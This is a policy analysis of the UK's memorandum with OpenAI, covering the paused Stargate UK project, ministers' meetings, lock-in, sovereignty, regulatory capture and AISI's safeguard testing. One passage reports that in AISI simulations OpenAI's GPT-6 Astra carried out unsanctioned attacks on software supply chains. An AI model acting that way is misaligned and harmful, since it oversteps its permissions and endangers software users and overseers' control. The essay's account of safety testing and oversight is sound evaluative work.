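According to The Next Web, the Guardian reported in July 2026 that OpenAI had apparently never visited Cobalt Park before announcing the project. This is embarrassing but not decisive, because OpenAI was going to be a customer there and Nscale would have installed the chips. A company that rents computing power has less need to inspect a site than the company that builds on it.

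The lack of building work is stronger evidence that the plans were at an early stage. When OpenAI announced the pause, Computer Weekly found no planning applications for data centre capacity at Cobalt Park and no construction under way. The site already had about 35 megawatts of capacity, so Nscale might have put some chips in existing buildings, but OpenAI and its partners never announced that any had arrived.

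The government had launched the North East AI Growth Zone with a promise of up to £30 billion in private investment and more than 5,000 jobs. According to its release, *North East England set for billions in investment and thousands of jobs*, the £30 billion consisted of £10 billion that the investment firm Blackstone had "already committed" to a separate data centre site at Blyth and £20 billion that unnamed future partners might invest. In the same release, however, the chairman of Blackstone Europe called the £10 billion "projected investment", which is less firm than a commitment.

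Officials described Stargate UK as separate from Blackstone's money and gave no amount for it, so the pause did not remove £30 billion, or any publicly known sum, from the region. The loss of a prominent early customer may, however, make the unnamed £20 billion harder to attract. The North East Combined Authority's *AI Growth Zone prospectus*, written to promote the area, repeats the £30 billion figure and presents Cobalt Park as one of the zone's two anchor sites.

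The £30 billion is a different figure from the £31 billion that American companies pledged across the whole country during the same week. DSIT told the Guardian that it was "not playing an active role in auditing" such pledges, according to The Next Web.

Some reports also confuse Cobalt Park with Loughton in Essex, where Nscale planned a supercomputer with 23,040 Nvidia chips. A Guardian reporter visited the Loughton site in March 2026 and found a working scaffolding yard. The Next Web included the yard in its story about Stargate UK, but Loughton was a different project, with Microsoft as the planned main tenant. Microsoft has since withdrawn, as DCD's *Microsoft pulls out of delayed Nscale data center in Loughton, Essex* reported. The yard is a reason to doubt Nscale's timetables, so it has some bearing on Stargate UK, but it is not evidence about OpenAI's conduct.

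### The position in late 2026

OpenAI does not appear to have restarted Stargate UK by early December 2026, though it has never announced a cancellation. Kirkwood (2026), in *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions*, wrote in October that companies had abandoned investment pledges linked to the deal, a stronger word than OpenAI's "pausing". In July, Nscale, BT and Nvidia were still going ahead without OpenAI on a smaller scheme for up to 14 megawatts of AI capacity at three existing BT sites.

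Neither Andy Burnham's government nor OpenAI seems to have announced that it has renewed, replaced or ended the memorandum. It has no end date, so it did not need renewing, and the July 2025 text is still on GOV.UK. Before taking office, Burnham suggested that he would drop his predecessor's "tech boosterism", according to Kirkwood, but he has not publicly said that this includes the memorandum.

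It is also unclear who is now responsible for the memorandum, because Burnham split DSIT's work between the Cabinet Office, the business department under Jonathan Reynolds and the culture department. *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) reports that the culture department took over the Incubator for AI. A consultant who works with the government told Ball he expected to get nothing done before September or October while officials changed places.

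The government has not publicly said which department now holds the memorandum. When ministers close a department, its contracts and other legal obligations normally pass to a successor. The memorandum created no legal obligations, so it could end up with no department responsible for it. The Cabinet Office is the most likely place to ask about it, because AISI and public-sector AI adoption now sit there and Narayan makes announcements through it, as he did on 3 December in *British AI innovators team up with leading Indian tech firms* (2026). An MP with a question about data centres might still have to send it to Reynolds, who is now responsible for AI infrastructure.

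## How close an AI company and the state should be

Some critics would have objected to the memorandum even if DSIT and OpenAI had written it precisely, because they distrusted the relationship behind it. They thought ministers were "too close" to the company, which can mean that OpenAI had better access to ministers than others did, that public bodies would come to depend on its products, that Britain would lose control of a technology it needs, or that the state would stop overseeing the company properly. Any one of these can be true without the others. For example, a department can depend on a supplier whose managers no minister has met.

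### Privileged access

The premises of the complaint about access are that OpenAI got time with ministers that other interested people did not, and that ministers acted differently as a result.

Kyle dined with Altman in March and April 2025. DSIT's official list of ministers' meetings (DSIT, 2025) shows that Kyle met OpenAI on 11 and 16 April. Officials said the first meeting was to discuss priorities that might lead to collaboration with the government. The second covered public services, AI Growth Zones and "potential collaboration". The memorandum included both public services and Growth Zones three months later, so Kyle and OpenAI were probably already discussing something like it. Another minister, Maggie Jones, met the company on 29 May about support for businesses.

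Each entry is a single line that lists the company but not the people who attended, so one of these meetings may have been the April dinner. The entries also don't show who proposed the partnership. OpenAI may have lobbied a reluctant minister, or Kyle may have pursued OpenAI, as the Action Plan encouraged him to do.

Stacey and Milmo (2025) reported in *Minister accused over surge in meetings with US big tech firms* that Kyle had met people close to or representing the sector 28 times in six months, nearly 70% more often than his predecessor, Michelle Donelan. Tech.eu's *UK Tech Minister "too cosy" with Google and Amazon* (2025) counted 15 meetings with seven American companies, including OpenAI, in the first three months of 2025. These counts are good evidence that Kyle gave the industry a lot of his time, but poor evidence that it influenced him, because the government had just adopted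 a plan to form partnerships with AI companies, and even a minister who drove hard bargains would have needed the meetings.

Kyle answered the Guardian in a speech on 9 July 2025, twelve days before he signed the memorandum (Kyle, 2025, *Peter Kyle's speech at Google Cloud Summit London*). He accepted the 70% figure and said he would not apologise for meeting technology companies, since "that is the job". He added that he also met regulators, the creative sector and the families of social media victims. DSIT's list supports this. That spring he discussed copyright with news publishers and with Björn Ulvaeus of ABBA, and children's data with a bereaved mother. But more than a dozen news organisations shared one roundtable, while OpenAI had two meetings in less than a week and was the only company listed at each.

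A minister's remarks in meetings are better evidence than the number of meetings he held. According to Democracy for Sale's *Revealed*, Kyle asked the head of Google to "sense check" AI policy and told Amazon he would "advocate" for it to the competition watchdog. A company that can check a policy before the public sees it has a chance to change it, which the company's critics lack. But Kyle made these remarks to other companies, so they are evidence of his general approach, not of what OpenAI obtained.

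Outsiders rarely get that kind of detail. DSIT's *Response* (2025) records that the department released only part of the information when someone asked for briefings and notes from several of Kyle's 2024 meetings, including those with Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. Some contacts never appear in the published lists. The Guardian's *Starmer adviser held 16 undisclosed meetings with top US tech bosses* revealed that Varun Chandra, a business adviser in Downing Street, had discussed regulation and AI with six American companies. OpenAI was not one of them, but the case shows that a gap in the lists does not prove that nobody met.

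OpenAI clearly had easy access to Kyle before the signing. Its main rivals had access too, and Anthropic and Cohere had signed their own memoranda earlier. Any privilege OpenAI had was over small British firms and members of the public, who were much less likely to get a private meeting.

### Dependence on a supplier

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation that studies how data and AI affect society, argued that voluntary partnerships bypass the usual scrutiny of procurement and ignore the risk of lock-in. A public body is locked in when it has built so much of its work around one supplier that leaving would be very expensive. A department that buys software normally has to compare suppliers and justify the price, but a memorandum with no price in it avoids those steps. Officials who attend a company's workshops and plan projects with its staff may still go on to write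 a contract that suits its product.

The government's explanation of another deal fits the first part of that argument. A government source told the Guardian that ministers had not put the July 2025 agreement with Google Cloud out to tender because no money was changing hands. Kirkwood (2025), in *UK Deepens Dependence on US Tech with New OpenAI Partnership*, quoted this as a cause for concern about both Google and OpenAI. She also expected that start-ups using OpenAI's technology would benefit most if the company guided the government's work with start-ups.

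The institute found that 84% of people worried about the government favouring the technology sector. That distrust should matter to ministers who want the public to accept AI in courts and schools, though it does not show that officials have favoured anyone.

Kyle devoted much of the Google speech to lock-in, but he was talking about older suppliers. He said that more than a quarter of public sector systems ran on outdated technology, rising to 70% in some police forces and NHS trusts. Some public bodies had signed contracts decades earlier that made leaving expensive or impossible, and the suppliers then raised prices year after year. He proposed moving to modern cloud services and bargaining centrally. Hundreds of public bodies were negotiating alone with large technology companies, while the public sector spent £21 billion a year on technology.

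Central bargaining should get better prices, but it doesn't guarantee that leaving a supplier will be cheaper when the next contract is negotiated. A single agreement covering much of the state could also replace many small dependencies with one large one. Whether that happens depends on contract terms, such as a department's right to take its data and configurations elsewhere, and the memorandum contains no such terms.

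The memorandum includes a disclaimer meant to keep it separate from future procurement. This helps prevent formal favouritism, since a rival could object if officials cited the memorandum as a reason to choose OpenAI. But it does little to prevent lock-in, which comes from staff habits, training and the cost of switching suppliers.

The government's deals with OpenAI's rivals are a better reply. DSIT chose Anthropic for the GOV.UK assistant, Redbox, the civil service assistant, used models from three companies, and the Ministry of Justice made Microsoft's assistant its basic one. So far there is little evidence that the British state depends on OpenAI in particular. It is easier to argue that the state depends on a handful of large American companies, and signing more memoranda with them doesn't reduce that dependence.

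### Sovereignty

Kirkwood thought it ironic that ministers planned to build "sovereign AI" with an American company's technology. Her objection is easier to assess as three separate questions: where the data is stored, whose law applies to it and who controls the model.

Data stored in the UK through OpenAI's storage option is still within reach of US law, because the CLOUD Act covers the company. OpenAI also decides when to change a model, withdraw it or raise its price, and it answers to the US government. A British department could therefore keep all its data in the UK, settle every data protection concern and still be unable to get the next model.

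That risk became less hypothetical in 2026. American officials stopped Anthropic from offering its newest models to foreigners, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). Some months later, in September, the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them, and a senior official's explanation began, "Because they're American companies".

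Such interruptions are still the exception. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, found that, compared with the US, companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU. Smith cited the figures as evidence that regulation slows access in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026). She also pointed out that Britain has no general-purpose AI developer of its own, which weakens the case for refusing OpenAI's help. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but its parent company is American. If the government insisted on British control of the most capable models, it would have to go without them for now.

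Ministers eventually gave their own definition of sovereign AI capability. The House of Commons science committee asked Liz Kendall, who succeeded Kyle as technology secretary, what the term meant, how much of this capability the UK had and how she would measure it. Kendall (2025) replied that the UK needed domestic infrastructure to develop and run AI systems, and British companies able to compete with established ones. She then listed spending, including up to £100 million for British AI hardware and £250 million to give researchers and start-ups free computing power. She did not assess the UK's current position or say how she would measure progress.

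By Kendall's definition, OpenAI could have contributed to sovereignty through Stargate UK, because data centres count as infrastructure. But OpenAI is also one of the established companies that British firms are supposed to compete with. The partnership may give Britain better services and more computing power, but ministers would have described it more accurately as access to advanced AI than as control over it.

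### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when a public body comes to serve the industry it is meant to oversee. Because ministers promote OpenAI as an investor, departments buy its products, and AISI tests its models, critics fear that officials will be too lenient with a company their colleagues need. Engadget suggested that OpenAI's likely strategy was to have regulators depend on its tools, which would make them more inclined to favour it in policy decisions. Kirkwood thought ministers might trade away AI legislation to please the Trump administration, and that regulation was unlikely if they let OpenAI direct the country's AI strategy.

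AISI is an awkward case for this argument because it is not a regulator and cannot fine a company or stop a release. A company could still influence what AISI tests, how bluntly it reports and how readily ministers act on the results. In July 2026 the Cabinet Office took over both AISI and AI adoption across the public sector, which brought the two roles closer together. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) advised AISI against leading adoption because it would overstretch the technical staff. Staying out of it would also protect AISI's independence.

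### What AISI did with OpenAI

AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025, two months before Kyle and Altman signed the memorandum. It tested the safeguards for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, which OpenAI released that summer. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company gave AISI prototypes and internal information, and the two teams met about once a week. AISI looked for weaknesses, OpenAI made changes, and AISI tested again.

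AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Depending on the report, OpenAI changed its products, corrected how it enforced its rules, or retrained parts of its monitoring system. OpenAI reported that AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger. In *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, AISI confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic had given it in-depth access and said its evaluations had benefited. Both OpenAI and AISI had reason to present the work favourably, and outsiders cannot check the reports. But the account is specific about what changed, and the fixes are the kind one would hope to see from competent testing.

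The strongest argument for voluntary access is that engineers who want to help can explain how a system works, build special versions for testing and fix a fault within days. Parliament could require a company to hand over a model, but it would struggle to make engineers volunteer what they know in a weekly conversation. A company that feared penalties might also communicate more through its lawyers.

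OpenAI cannot credit the memorandum for this work, which had already begun. The parties said a new information-sharing programme might follow, but none has been made public. Since July 2025, AISI has announced agreements with Google DeepMind, ElevenLabs and Microsoft on its blog, but no such programme with OpenAI. AISI and OpenAI may have set one up without announcing it, as security work sometimes requires. They were sharing information by September 2025, but they had also done so before the memorandum.

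Google DeepMind's research memorandum with AISI, signed in December 2025, is much clearer about the work. It is separate from the company's wider memorandum with the government. *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) lists three subjects: monitoring how AI systems reason, the effects of AI on people's wellbeing, and its effects on the economy. The company promised to share proprietary models, data and ideas, and to publish joint reports. Microsoft's agreement, from May 2026, covers tests of dangerous capabilities and safeguards, and research into how society can withstand AI's risks.

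A better document doesn't necessarily mean better access, however. OpenAI and AISI did in-depth work together in 2025 without a detailed public agreement. The advantage of Google DeepMind's text is that an MP can ask in a year's time whether the joint reports have appeared.

### When a tester depends on consent

AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote that it relies on the goodwill of the leading developers, and in autumn 2026 that goodwill was not enough.

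Politico reported on 24 September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back models from British testers, and a British official confirmed the request the next day. The White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared them with partners, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Anthropic had already kept its Mythos 5.1 model from AISI. Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI* (2026) reports that this was the second time in a month that the company had not submitted a model. OpenAI declined to comment.

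The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed its decision, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). AISI had access again 17 days after the first report. That is short for a diplomatic dispute, but long enough to matter if a company releases a model during it.

The interruption came from the US government, which could affect AISI through the companies AISI depends on. Most critics in 2025 had worried about OpenAI gaining too much influence over the British state. The memorandum did not protect AISI, because OpenAI had promised it nothing specific. Even a firmer promise might not have held if Washington had insisted.

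AISI's behaviour during those 17 days is some evidence against capture. On 28 September it published a finding that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models had. A timid institute could have waited until its access was secure. Outsiders cannot tell from published findings what AISI chose not to publish, but this finding would have been an obvious one to withhold.

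Ministers began to consider new laws at about the same time. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), published on 12 October, the government said it would explore strengthening the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is meant to protect essential services from cyber-attacks. According to Smith, who opposed the lack of scrutiny, within days the government had proposed a clause that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and impose sanctions if they refused. She wrote that a developer could fall under the clause if, for example, an energy company used its model. Ministers' power under the clause would be broad, but it is not the same as a right for AISI to see every new model before release.

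AISI still lacked such a right in mid-November. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, listed the lack of statutory powers over access to models among ten gaps in the UK's approach. The committee's MPs praised AISI's work but warned that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither early access nor "action when public and company safety assessments differ". A company can give AISI access to a model and still release it whatever AISI finds.

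The committee also acknowledged that a new law would face an obstacle, since American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models outside the UK's legal reach. Parliament could threaten to keep a company out of the British market, but carrying out the threat would deprive British hospitals and businesses of its model. Legal powers would probably work best as a backstop, with companies continuing to cooperate voluntarily to avoid an order.

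### The biosecurity laboratory

In October 2026 ministers announced a £100 million laboratory that will use AI to detect and monitor biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in credits for their models, and Google DeepMind and Basecamp Research, a London start-up, will also support the laboratory. Koopman (2026), in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic back £100m UK AI biosecurity lab*, reported that the laboratory is part of a £165 million national initiative on AI and biosecurity. Narayan said it would help ensure that Britain "leads the world in AI safety and security".

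The laboratory is a more definite project than anything in the July 2025 memorandum, with a purpose, a budget and a stated maximum for the companies' contribution. Researchers may get access to models they could not otherwise afford. The £200 million is not equivalent to cash, because researchers can spend credits only on the donors' products and a credit normally costs a company less than its face value. Scientists who build their methods around those models may find it expensive to switch when the credits run out, although having two suppliers should help.

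The laboratory also adds to the concern about capture. The government will rely on OpenAI and Anthropic for help against biological threats while AISI tests whether people could misuse the same companies' models to create such threats. A harsh finding from AISI could embarrass a partner that another part of the government needs. Ministers could reduce the pressure on AISI by publishing the terms of the credits, including whether and for what reasons a company may withdraw them early.
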